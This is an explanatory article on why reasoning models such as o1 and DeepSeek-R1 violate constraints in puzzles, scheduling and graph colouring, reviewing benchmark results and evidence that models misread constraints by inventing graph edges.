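# Why reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 break constraints: misread constraints and unchecked answers

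## Constraint problems and the steps at which an answer can go wrong

A constraint satisfaction problem is the task of giving each variable a value from its allowed set so that every constraint holds. Examples include sudokus, school timetables, and seating plans that must keep certain guests apart. Reasoning models are language models that developers train, largely by reinforcement learning (strengthening whatever behaviour earns a reward), to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI announced o1, an early and influential reasoning model, in September 2024, and such models now solve many constraint problems that earlier language models could not. But they still sometimes return a timetable with a clash in it, or call a solvable puzzle impossible, after pages of careful-looking reasoning. Researchers attribute these errors to the model working from the wrong constraints, failing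 to check its answer, or ending its search before it has covered the possibilities.

### Variables, domains and constraints

A constraint satisfaction problem has a set of variables $X$, a domain $D_i$ of possible values for each variable, and a set of constraints $C$, each of which permits only some combinations of values. An assignment gives every variable a value from its domain. An assignment is a solution if it satisfies every constraint in $C$.

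Ordinary scheduling is a constraint problem. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan et al., 2025) describes several everyday tasks in terms of variables, domains and constraints. In its calendar task, the variables are the start and end of a meeting, the domain is every pair of times between 9 and 17 in which the end comes after the start, and the constraints are the meeting's length and the times when somebody is busy. If times are limited to whole hours, there are only 36 candidates, few enough to check by hand.

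Graph colouring gives a still smaller example. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of the pairs, and the task is to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Take four vertices, numbered 0 to 3, with edges 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3, so that they lie along a path, and allow two colours. The variables are the colours $x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3$, each domain is {red, blue}, and the constraints are

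$$C = \{x_0 \neq x_1,\; x_1 \neq x_2,\; x_2 \neq x_3\}.$$

There are $2^4 = 16$ assignments. Two of them are solutions: red, blue, red, blue, and the same thing with the colours swapped.

Either of these can serve as a witness, a concrete assignment offered as proof that the problem has a solution. If the graph also had an edge 0–2, vertices 0, 1 and 2 would form a triangle, which needs three colours. With only two colours available, no witness would exist, and the problem would be infeasible, or unsatisfiable. Calling a solvable problem infeasible is a false-infeasible answer.

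Ordinary software handles such problems with two kinds of program, solvers and checkers. A solver searches for a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. SAT solvers do this for formulas made of true-or-false variables, and SMT solvers extend the method to things like arithmetic. A sound checker takes a proposed assignment and accepts it only if it satisfies every constraint in the checker's input. For graph colouring, the checker in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) is a single loop that goes through the edges and rejects the colouring if any edge has the same colour at both ends.

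### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Most of the early evidence about reasoning models and constraints comes from two model families, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI introduced o1 on 12 September 2024. Until then, developers had trained language models mainly to predict the next piece of text, with a smaller round of tuning on human examples and preferences afterwards. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a further stage, large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought, and credits it with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one fails. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong school pupils, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 per cent. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its final answer, and showed users a model-written summary. OpenAI has since retired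 o1-preview and o1-mini and deprecated o1.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its model DeepSeek-R1 and much of the method used to train it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company first trained a forerunner, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and a rule-based program scored each one on whether its final answer was correct and whether its reasoning was between designated tags. Each update then made the outputs that scored above the group's average more likely. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses also grew longer and came to include rechecking and changes of approach, often with the word "wait". DeepSeek then built R1 itself in several stages, adding supervised examples and rewards for readable language and helpfulness.

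The accuracy reward in this recipe depends only on the final answer. A trace that misstates a constraint on its third line but still reaches the right answer gets the same accuracy reward as one that states every constraint correctly. Training of this kind therefore pushes the model to copy constraints faithfully only to the extent that copying errors lead to wrong answers.

Anyone who runs R1 can read its reasoning trace. Of the models tested in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini Beta also exposed their traces, while o1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview did not. Direct evidence of where the reasoning went wrong therefore comes mostly from models with open traces. For the others, researchers have only the final answers and any accompanying explanations. Even an open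 trace may not accurately report the process that led to the answer.

### Capture, search and verification

To solve a written problem correctly, a model has to capture the constraints, search for an answer and verify it. Capture succeeds if the set of constraints the model actually works from, $C'$, equals the set in the prompt, $C$. Search means finding an assignment $x$ that satisfies $C'$ or establishing that none exists. Verification means testing $x$ before giving it as the answer. These steps are often interleaved in a real trace, where the model may test a half-finished colouring or reread the prompt partway through. We use the three steps to classify errors, not to describe how the model works internally.

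The path graph shows how the errors differ. Suppose the model invents an edge 0–2. It then reasons correctly that two colours are not enough for the resulting triangle, and answers "impossible". This is a capture failure, in which the model adds, drops or alters constraints and so works from a different set than the one stated.

Now suppose the model drops the edge 2–3 instead. Nothing then restricts vertex 3, so the model can accept red, blue, red, red, which breaks the dropped constraint. It could just as easily pick blue for vertex 3 and be right by luck. Two of the four assignments that satisfy the shortened list are true solutions, so a capture failure may not show in the answer. An invented edge may not show either. For example, adding an edge 0–3 turns the path into a square, but both solutions still work.

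If the model only adds constraints, anything that satisfies $C'$ also satisfies $C$, so with sound search and checking it will never return an invalid assignment, but it may give a false-infeasible answer. If it only drops constraints, every true solution still satisfies $C'$, so it will never call a solvable problem impossible, but it may return an assignment that breaks a rule, or return one for a problem that has no solution. Altering a constraint amounts to dropping one and adding another, so either error can follow. For instance, a model that misreads 2–3 as 1–3 may again return red, blue, red, red.

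A search failure can happen even when the model has read all three edges correctly. Suppose it first colours both ends of the path red. Vertices 1 and 2 must then both be blue, but they can't be, because an edge joins them. The model needs to go back and recolour vertex 3. If it answers "impossible" instead, it has ruled out four of the sixteen assignments and guessed about the other twelve. In general, a search fails when the model guesses, gives up or runs out of tokens (the small units of text in which it writes) before it has found a solution or ruled out every candidate.

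If the model has the same correct edges but accepts red, blue, blue, red, the failure is in verification. Vertices 1 and 2 are both blue, and checking the coloring against edge 1–2 would have exposed the conflict. Verification also fails if the model finds red, blue, red, blue and wrongly rejects it.

A reader often can't tell from the final answer alone which step went wrong. A model may answer "impossible" because it invented an edge, abandoned the search, or rejected valid colourings. It may answer "red, blue, red, red" because it left out an edge, or because it listed every edge but checked the colouring incorrectly.

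The most important consequence is that checking an answer against $C'$ cannot reveal that $C'$ is wrong, because the original $C$ plays no part in the result. In the case of the dropped edge, red, blue, red, red passes both of the remaining tests, however many times and however carefully the model repeats them. To find the error, the model has to compare $C'$ with the problem statement, which is a second attempt at capture. It can do this because the prompt is still there to reread, and Heyman and Zylberberg informally noticed a considerable number of responses in which the trace introduced a false edge and later corrected it.

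A language model can still misstate constraints when a solver does the search. Some systems use the model as a formalizer, which translates the problem into a program or formal constraints from which the answer is computed. Amonkar and colleagues found formalizers that wrote constraints incorrectly. One gave a meeting window of 9 to 16 when the problem specified 9 to 18. The solver's error messages can't reveal this kind of mistake, because the program is well formed even though it describes a different problem.

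Reasoning models have made mistakes on graphs as small as this one. Heyman and Zylberberg tested models on two-colouring all 63 graphs that have four numbered vertices and at least one edge, including this path. They worded each problem in two ways, one mathematical and one about friends who refuse to wear the same colour of shirt, and ran each version five times, for 315 trials per model and wording. o1-mini made three errors in the mathematical wording and four in the other; DeepSeek-R1 made two and one. Eight of these ten errors were invalid colourings of graphs that have valid ones. The other two, both from o1-mini, were colourings of graphs that have no valid one. None of the errors was a false claim that a graph couldn't be coloured, though that became the most common error on larger graphs in the same work. Most of the newer models made no mistakes on the four-vertex set. The error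 rate for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 was low, about one per cent, but a loop of a few lines of code would have caught all ten errors.

### Why checking is cheap, and for whom

The colouring loop is one example of how an answer can be easier to check than to find. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but can be checked at a glance once finished. Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require as they grow, makes this precise with two classes. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains those for which a proposed witness can be checked within such a bound. Satisfiability is in NP, and the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that it arises in checking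 whether a set of specifications is consistent, for example when scheduling conference sessions.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. Colouring a map with three colours is NP-complete, as are tens of thousands of other problems. Either all of them have a fast method or none does, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Most theorists expect that none does, but the question, known as whether P equals NP, remains open. Their expectation concerns the worst cases as problems grow. Fortnow points out that even if it is correct, solvers and neural networks could still do well on the problems people care about.

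In October 2026, an OpenAI model made a major theoretical advance on 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause has three true-or-false terms. It found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains the result, and Anthropic published its own version in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The advance has no practical bearing on timetables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the OpenAI algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input that would fit in a computer's memory, and Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat the method inside today's practical SAT solvers.

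Computational hardness doesn't explain a language model's errors on the path graph, because colouring with two colours is easy at any size. Once one vertex is coloured, the edges determine the colour of every vertex connected to it. The problem is NP-complete only with three or more colours, and even then the instances in this literature are small for a computer. Eight vertices and four colours make 65,536 assignments, which a program can check in a moment. The search is harder for a model that has to write it out in words. A trace listing every assignment would exceed the 65,536 tokens that *DeepSeek-R1* reports as the longest output in R1-Zero's training, so the model has to prune the possibilities or answer without being certain.

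Checking an answer takes few steps for a model too, but this doesn't imply that the model is better at checking answers than at finding them, or that telling it to check its work will help. Complexity theory counts the steps of algorithms that carry out each step exactly. A language model can get any step wrong, so its reliability matters as much as the number of steps. Suppose a model misreads one edge in a hundred while checking a colouring. It would then check a graph with 21 edges without a mistake only about 81 per cent of the time. Stechly and colleagues go further and argue that if a language model's output is closer to approximate retrieval from its training data than to running an algorithm, the complexity of the task should be largely irrelevant to how well the model does.

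They tested the point on GPT-4, in a loop where the model proposed an answer, criticised it and tried again. In almost all of their test domains the loop made the results worse, because GPT-4 too often rejected its own valid answers. When a sound checker replaced GPT-4 as the critic, results improved substantially. However, GPT-4 had none of the training that produced o1 and R1, and DeepSeek reports that verification emerged in R1-Zero's traces without anyone teaching it explicitly. Reinforcement learning may well have made these models better checkers than GPT-4 was. Finding out how much better would take experiments on the models themselves, because the ease with which a program can check colourings doesn't show how well a model checks them.

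## How often reasoning models break constraints, from o1 to the models of 2026

Measured failure rates for reasoning models range from about one in a hundred answers on the four-vertex graphs above to almost every answer on some staffing problems. Much of that spread comes from differences between benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an automatic grader. They differ in how large the problems are, whether every problem has a solution, whether the model may run code, and what counts as a pass. A feasibility rate, the share of a model's answers that satisfy every constraint, is hard to interpret without those details.

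### Puzzles with most of the parts right

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LR2Bench*, tested o1-preview, o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and 13 other models on 850 puzzles: 200 sudokus, 200 logic puzzles (in which clues determine who goes with what), 150 crosswords, and 100 each of acrostics, cryptograms and drop quotes. In a drop quote, the solver is given each column's letters and must put them in the right rows to reveal a quotation. Sudokus and logic puzzles depend on their rules alone, but the other four kinds also require knowledge of words and phrases, so a wrong crossword entry may only mean that the model didn't know the answer to a clue.

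Chen and colleagues scored each answer mainly by the share of parts (such as sudoku cells or crossword words) that matched the published solution, and by exact match, which requires every part to be right. Averaged over the six kinds of puzzle, o1-preview got 58.7 per cent of the parts and 23.6 per cent of the puzzles right, while R1 got 58.4 and 20.0 per cent. GPT-4o, which had no training in long reasoning, got 43.7 per cent of the parts and 3.2 per cent of the puzzles right. It wrote about 1,500 tokens per puzzle, compared with roughly 10,000 for R1 and 11,000 for o1-preview.

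Some gap between accuracy on parts and on whole puzzles is expected, because even independent errors add up over many parts, as in the earlier example of a model checking 21 edges. But if R1's errors were independent, then at 58 per cent accuracy per part it would solve even a ten-part puzzle only about once in 200 attempts, and it solved one puzzle in five. Its errors must have clustered, so that it solved some puzzles completely and got others badly wrong. Constraint problems tend to produce such clusters, because a wrong digit early in a sudoku forces more wrong digits later. This also means that a grid with 58 per cent of its cells right isn't 58 per cent of the way to a solution. Blanks don't explain R1's score, because it filled in every part, although some other models stopped before finishing.

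### Schedules with more and more rules

*R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) measured how well models schedule projects as constraints accumulate. Models had to give each job in a project a start time. In the simplest problems, every rule had the form "job A must finish before job B starts". Level 1 had one such rule, level 2 had two, and so on up to level 200. Each level had ten problems, and no rule in a problem followed from the others. A program can solve these problems easily, in a number of steps proportional to the number of jobs plus the number of rules.

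A harder set added earliest start times, deadlines, periods when a resource was unavailable, and pairs of jobs that could not overlap. A third set put the same kinds of rules into a story about moving server racks between data centres. A solver confirmed that every problem had a valid schedule, so "impossible" was never the right answer. The models had one attempt at each problem and no tools.

The table gives each model's breakpoint, the first level at which fewer than 70 per cent of its schedules were valid. The ordering-only column is for projects with five stages.

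| Model | Ordering rules only | All kinds of rule | Data-centre move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | above 200 | above 200 | 95 |
| o3-pro | above 200 | above 200 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | above 200 | 40 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 199 | 50 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 1 | 1 |

Breakpoints are noisy because each level has only ten problems. A model with an 85 per cent success rate at every level would have about a one in twenty chance of falling below the threshold at any given level, and would probably record a breakpoint within the first twenty levels. The overall rates are less noisy. Across the two harder sets, GPT-5 produced valid schedules 84.7 per cent of the time, o3-pro 66.0 per cent, Grok 4 48.7 per cent and R1 10.0 per cent.

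Jain and Wetter conclude that the models fail because different constraints interact, not because the chains of dependent jobs are long. One of their sample problems, from the lowest level of the data-centre set, shows such an interaction. Two racks need a convoy that carries one rack at a time, taking 33 minutes for rack 1 and 58 for rack 2. The crews can't get either rack ready before the convoy goes out of service at minute 41. The convoy is available again from minute 88 to minute 169, but that is 81 minutes and the two trips take 91, so one rack has to wait until the convoy returns at minute 203. If rack 2 waits, it arrives at minute 261 and its 41-minute installation ends at minute 302, after its deadline of minute 300. Rack 2 therefore has to travel first. No single rule in the prompt requires this, and a model that sends rack 1 first will meet no conflict until it tries to install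 rack 2.

The conclusion fits Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did well on ordering rules and poorly once other kinds of rule were added. It fits GPT-5 and o3-pro less well, because both stayed above 70 per cent at every level of the abstract set with all kinds of rule, then scored lower on the data-centre version. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the later levels, o3-pro fell from 0.931 to 0.214, while Grok 4 rose from 0.183 to 0.483. The data-centre wording may have caused o3-pro's drop, but those problems also had a different structure, with a single forklift that many jobs needed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording.

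### Business decisions without a solver

*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, February 2026) tested models on optimisation, where a plan has to be valid and also as cheap, quick or profitable as possible. It contains 200 tasks, 20 in each of ten business domains such as delivery routing, shift rosters and the choice of warehouse sites. A language-model agent wrote the scenarios, and Gurobi, a commercial solver, found a solution to each and proved it optimal. Six models answered each task once, without tools and with a limit of 64,000 output tokens. A program checked every constraint, and a single violation made the answer infeasible.

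GPT-5.2-pro had the best feasibility rate, 65.0 per cent, followed by GPT-5.2 at 64.0. Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini both reached 50.5, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 49.0, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 44.5. Valid answers averaged between 89 and 96 per cent of the optimum, depending on the model. Tso and colleagues infer that satisfying the constraints is the main difficulty, though they point out that getting within 5 or 10 per cent of the optimum is often straightforward once a plan is valid. GPT-5.2-pro's plans were both valid and within 0.1 per cent of the optimum on 30.5 per cent of the tasks, and no model did better.

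Feasibility varied greatly between domains. Across the six models, it was 85.0 per cent for choosing warehouse and depot sites, 41.7 per cent for vehicle routing, 26.7 per cent for packing items into bins, 8.3 per cent for project planning and 0.8 per cent for assigning crews (one valid plan in 120 attempts). Without project planning and crew assignment, GPT-5.2-pro's overall rate would have been about 81 per cent.

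Tso and colleagues also sorted all 4,314 violations by type. Project planning accounted for 1,412, mostly jobs given fewer time periods than they needed, and crew assignment for 1,346. The researchers attribute both to models misunderstanding the structure of the problem. Another 691 violations came from bin packing, where models mostly put items into bins that did not exist, such as one they called "b2-1". In routing, portfolio and shift problems (615 violations), models typically understood the task but broke a particular rule, such as a customer's delivery window. A further 105 were mostly narrow misses on budgets or capacities. Because these figures count violations rather than answers, one misunderstanding that affects every job in a plan adds far more to the total than one missed delivery.

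Six models from three companies all fail in the same way on nearly every task, so the wording of the task may also be a cause. Suppose the checker computes a job's length as finish minus start, while the model counts both the first and last periods. Every job would then come out one period short. Likewise, "b2-1" looks like a natural name for the first bin of type b2. The example prompt that Tso and colleagues print comes from another domain, so it can't show whether the wording caused these failures. Such a mismatch would still be a capture failure, but a clearer prompt might fix it.

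Of the 1,200 runs, 22 failed because the model returned nothing the checker could read, rather than because it broke a rule. In 18 of those, the model had used its whole output allowance on reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 13 of the 22. Each model also had to state the value of its plan, such as the total cost, and each got this figure wrong on 20 to 34 of the 200 tasks. On one task, GPT-5.2-pro produced a correct assignment but reported a value 2.3 times the true one.

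### Problems that may have no solution

The benchmarks so far contain only solvable problems, so they can't show whether a model recognises an impossible one. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes both solvable and impossible problems. The tasks are colouring graphs, placing queens on a chessboard, completing Latin squares, and building graphs with certain properties. A model has to give a solution or state that none exists. A solver determined in advance whether each problem had a solution, then checked the models' solutions and accepted any valid one.

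The easy set has 266 problems, and the hard set has 329, of which 31 per cent have no solution. The table gives percentages for six of the twelve models. A yes or no counts as right if the model correctly stated whether a solution exists, even if its witness is wrong.

| Model | Easy set | Hard set | Right yes or no, hard set | Hard set with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.6 | 66.9 | 79.0 | 80.9 |
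| Grok 4.20 | 85.0 | 58.1 | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 51.7 | 67.2 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3 | 42.6 | 56.8 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.7 | 39.5 | 49.2 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2 | 18.5 | 72.0 | 70.5 |

The hard-set scores understate how well the six frontier models used to select the problems do on constraint problems in general, because Pati and colleagues admitted a problem only if at least one of those models had failed it. For example, if each of the six failed 10 per cent of a large pool, independently of the others, about 47 per cent of the pool would pass the filter. Each model would then fail 21 per cent of the remaining problems, more than double its true failure rate. The filter makes sense for a benchmark that has to separate strong models, but GPT-5.5's score of 66.9 does not mean that it fails a third of constraint problems in general.

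Every model did better at saying whether a solution exists than at the full task. Pati and colleagues call the difference the witness gap and conclude that deciding existence is easier than constructing a solution. For GPT-5.5, the gap consists of 40 problems on which it correctly said that a solution existed but then gave an invalid one, more than a fifth of its correct "yes" answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a much larger gap, 53.5 points, but it ran without extended reasoning. Its score of 72.0 per cent on yes-or-no answers was only 2.7 points above the 69.3 per cent that a model would get by always saying "yes".

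GPT-5.5 failed 109 problems in the hard set. It reached the limit of 16,384 output tokens on 55 of them, gave an invalid witness on 40, and got the yes-or-no answer wrong on only 10. The other four failures were miscellaneous. So about half of its failures may be due as much to the token limit as to the model.

Grok 4.20 failed differently, misjudging whether a solution existed on 101 problems but almost never running out of tokens. It was right on 93 per cent of the problems without a solution, so roughly 94 of the 101 errors must have been solvable problems that it called impossible. That is about four in ten of the solvable problems. The graders didn't require proof of impossibility, so answering "impossible" so often also earned it credit on the problems where that was correct. A program that always answered "impossible" would have scored 30.7 per cent, a higher score than three of the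 twelve models got.

Pati and colleagues then let the models write and run Python programs, with SAT and SMT solvers available, for up to eight rounds. The six frontier models gained 28 points on average. The average gain across all twelve models was about 20 points, though GPT-OSS-120B lost three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, rising from 18.5 to 70.5 per cent, presumably because the programs did the searching it had not done in its reasoning.

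Giving GPT-5.5 tools cut the number of answers that ran out of tokens from 55 to 10, but the number of invalid witnesses rose slightly, from 40 to 44. Some of those 44 may be problems on which the model had previously run out of tokens. Even so, access to a solver did not stop it from submitting wrong solutions. One reason may be that it often did not use the solver, since 47 per cent of its programs were plain loops that tried candidates one by one.

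The number of rounds also mattered a great deal. When Pati and colleagues recounted the recorded runs, including only those in which the model had finished within four rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 70.5 to 33.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 from 80.9 to 63.2. The models ran without a stated limit and might have finished sooner with one, so the reduced scores are lower bounds on what they could do in four rounds. The drops still suggest that models tend to write a program, find a problem and try again, and rarely get the program right the first time.

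### Many simple constraints at once

Scheduling and combinatorial problems are hard partly because they require search. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) tested constraints that mostly require little search. A prompt might ask for a short essay with exactly three paragraphs that avoids a certain letter and includes certain words. Vasileva combined between one and twelve constraints from a pool of 36 types, removed contradictory combinations, and used programs to check the responses of 15 models, some of which were not reasoning models.

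Averaged over all the models, the rate of meeting each individual constraint fell by about 8 per cent of its value for every constraint added. The rate of meeting all of them fell much faster. With eight constraints, models met any given constraint about 41 per cent of the time and all eight 5.7 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 was the strongest, and its rate of meeting every constraint fell below half at seven constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve models at three or fewer.

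Vasileva found that a model that broke one rule in a response was only slightly more likely to break another, unless both depended on the same thing, such as the number of sentences. On her account, the collapse can be explained without interference between rules, because the chance of following all of them is the product of many probabilities below one. This suggests that a long list of rules would be a problem even if the rules were unrelated. In Jain and Wetter's schedules, by contrast, one decision restricts the next.

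She also tried some remedies, each on three models. Asking for a plan first made no consistent difference. A second pass to check and revise the response raised GPT-5.5's threshold from seven constraints to eight, lifted DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of complete success by 11.5 points and had no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. Taking the best of five attempts raised the threshold by one or two constraints. That was about two-fifths of the improvement expected if the attempts had been independent, because a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again. A larger output limit could matter more than any of these remedies. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second when its limit rose from 4,096 tokens to 16,384.

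An average over individual constraints can also hide near-total failure on the ones that matter. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?* (Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models, on setting the generators and voltages of an electricity grid. The models passed 55 to 60 per cent of the individual checks, and those trained for reasoning did no better overall. Nearly all the passes were for keeping each generator and voltage within its limits, which a model can do by picking a plausible number. The other checks, about 40 per cent of the total, tested whether the power flowing into and out of each point balanced, which depends on the whole grid. QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, passed fewer than 1 per cent of those.

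Results from the second half of 2026 still vary widely with the problems. In *SCHEDBench* (2026), models wrote solver code for scheduling problems with paraphrased and reordered constraints, and on average their code produced a valid schedule for only 17.4 per cent of the problems. In the same month, *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) reported on 77 smaller problems, including seating plans and timetables, that stated every constraint in full. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, scored 74.0 per cent when it answered directly and 98.7 per cent when it reasoned step by step. It also invented solutions for 3 of the 14 infeasible problems when it answered directly, but for none when it reasoned step by step.

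### The newest models

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published scores on any of these benchmarks for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The nearest evidence concerns models that can run programs. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave Astra open problems from public libraries, including ten for which commercial solvers had failed to find or prove the best solution despite nine years of development. Astra could write code and search the internet, and it worked for about half an hour per problem. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026), it proved a solution optimal in 11 to 34 minutes on three of these problems. Rybin adds that Anthropic had obtained similar results two weeks earlier with 300 agents running Fable 5.2.

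A model that can design its own search algorithms for problems of this size would very likely beat the best results in *MathConstraint* if it could use tools. Results on easier material suggest that it would still sometimes break constraints when answering directly. On *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of questions that people find easy, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning setting answered more than 93 per cent correctly on a single try, but only 74 per cent when it had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of the question. Most of the errors involved reading images, so these results are weak evidence about how models handle timetables. They are still a reason to be careful with the one-attempt scores above, which can't show how often a model would solve the same problem again.

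### What the scores leave open

A feasibility rate shows how often answers fail, and a list of violations shows which rules they broke, but neither shows why. In Jain and Wetter's results, o3-pro scheduled about 95 per cent of the ordering-only problems correctly, so it could evidently follow rules about which job comes first. Yet 93.7 per cent of the violations in its invalid schedules were of those same rules. It may have overlooked one of them in a long list. It may have kept track of the rule but added up the times wrongly and never checked the result. Or it may have failed to find a schedule that met the deadlines and submitted the best one it had. In each case the verifier would have recorded the same violation, a job that started too early.

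The answers in which Grok 4.20 wrongly called a problem infeasible are just as ambiguous. Telling the possible explanations apart requires either the reasoning trace or an experiment that changes only one step.

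## The view that models misread the constraints

A model that breaks a rule may have reasoned well about the wrong problem. It may have added an edge to a graph, read an "or" as an "and", or lost a rule from earlier in the conversation, and then correctly solved the altered problem. This would explain how pages of sound deduction can lead to a wrong answer, and why rereading the deduction often turns up no error. If so, a model that tends to invent constraints should often call solvable problems impossible, and the invented constraints should appear in its trace.

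The strongest evidence for this view comes from Heyman and Zylberberg, who found both of these signs and then tested experimentally whether the invented constraints were causing the errors.

### Invented edges

After the four-vertex graphs, Heyman and Zylberberg used graphs with eight vertices and four colours. They drew 50 random graphs for each number of edges from 14 to 23, out of a possible 28. Of these 500 graphs, 306 have a valid colouring and 194 have none. They gave each model every graph five times in the "Math" wording and five times in the "Friends" wording (the one about shirts). That makes 2,500 trials per model in each wording, 1,530 of them on colourable graphs.

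Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10 per cent of the colourable graphs wrong in the Math wording and more than 20 per cent in the Friends wording. At high reasoning effort, which lets a model think for longer, o3-mini made no errors in Math and two in Friends, while Grok 3 Mini made none in Math and five in Friends. For every model except Grok 3 Mini at high effort, the most common error was to say that a colourable graph was impossible to colour.

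Some of R1's traces included edges that were not in the prompt, which suggested a reason for its errors. GPT-4 had made the same mistake when checking colourings in experiments by Stechly and colleagues. Heyman and Zylberberg counted such cases by writing programs to find statements about edges in the responses, then reviewing the apparently false ones by hand. Their counts are roughly lower bounds, since the programs could miss some cases. Every model with an open trace produced at least some responses that included nonexistent edges.

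One of their sample prompts has a graph with 21 edges and shows how a single invented edge can make a four-colouring impossible. Vertices 1, 2 and 3 all have edges to one another, so they need three different colours. Vertices 5 and 7 each have edges to all three, so both must take the fourth colour, which is allowed because no edge joins 5 and 7. If a model invents that edge, it has five vertices that all conflict with one another, and it will correctly conclude that four colours are not enough.

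Heyman and Zylberberg tested this by checking whether each false-infeasible answer would be right if the invented edges existed. In the Math wording, 33 of R1's 39 false-infeasible answers passed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview in the Friends wording, 15 of 16 passed. But for Grok 3 Mini at low effort in the Math wording, only 17 of 143 did.

Some answers would pass the test by coincidence. The sample graph lacks seven of the 28 possible edges, and adding either 2–4 or 5–7 would make it uncolourable. A model that invented one of the seven at random, with no effect on its answer, would pass 29 per cent of the time on this graph. It would never pass on most of the colourable graphs with fewer edges, because no single extra edge makes them uncolourable. Coincidence is a poor explanation for R1's 85 per cent or Gemini's 94 per cent, but it could account for Grok's 12 per cent. Most of Grok's errors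 at low effort probably had some other cause, though the programs may have missed some invented edges.

The Gemini figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemini's trace is hidden, so the false edges come from the explanation it gave with its answer. If the model had already reached "impossible" for some other reason, it would have needed a false statement to justify that answer, and an edge that makes the graph uncolourable would serve. Some of Gemini's repeated trials also produced identical responses, so the 16 answers may contain fewer than 16 independent errors. R1's figure comes from its trace, where the false edge usually appears before the answer and so could have affected it.

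### Graphs that one extra edge makes uncolourable

Because traces can be inaccurate, Heyman and Zylberberg also looked for an effect in the final answers alone. They used the fact that models invent some edges much more often than others. In the Math wording, the most commonly invented edge was generally 6–7, followed by 5–6 and, less often, 5–7. In the Friends wording, it was the friendship between George and Heather, the seventh and eighth people in the list. The graphs are randomly generated in a way that does not distinguish between vertices, so this pattern must come from the models or from the way the prompts present the graphs.

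The researchers then generated two new sets of 400 colourable graphs, each with 20 to 23 edges. Every graph in the first set lacks at least one edge that would make it uncolourable if added. In the second set, which they call adversarial, the edge 6–7 would do this in every graph. If invented edges cause false-infeasible answers, errors should be more frequent on the first set than on the original colourable graphs, and most frequent on the adversarial set.

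This happened for almost every model in both wordings, although the pattern was less clear for models that made few errors. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini at low effort, the share of false-infeasible answers that passed the "would be right" test also rose greatly from one set to the next. The rise in the errors themselves is better evidence, because some of the rise in this share is automatic. On the adversarial graphs, any response that mentions a false edge 6–7 passes the test, whether or not the edge affected the answer.

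But the adversarial graphs may also be harder to search. Every valid colouring must give vertices 6 and 7 the same colour, since otherwise the graph could still be coloured after adding the edge between them. A model that was bad at exploring possible colourings might fail more often on such graphs even if it invented no edges.

In an earlier paper, Heyman and Zylberberg had themselves concluded that o1-mini and R1 were weak at exploring possibilities. They scored graphs by how easily one can colour them one vertex at a time without going back to change a colour, and found that both models made far more errors on graphs with low scores. However, the graphs they compared had different numbers of edges. Models make more errors on colourable graphs with more edges, so the number of edges alone could have produced the correlation.

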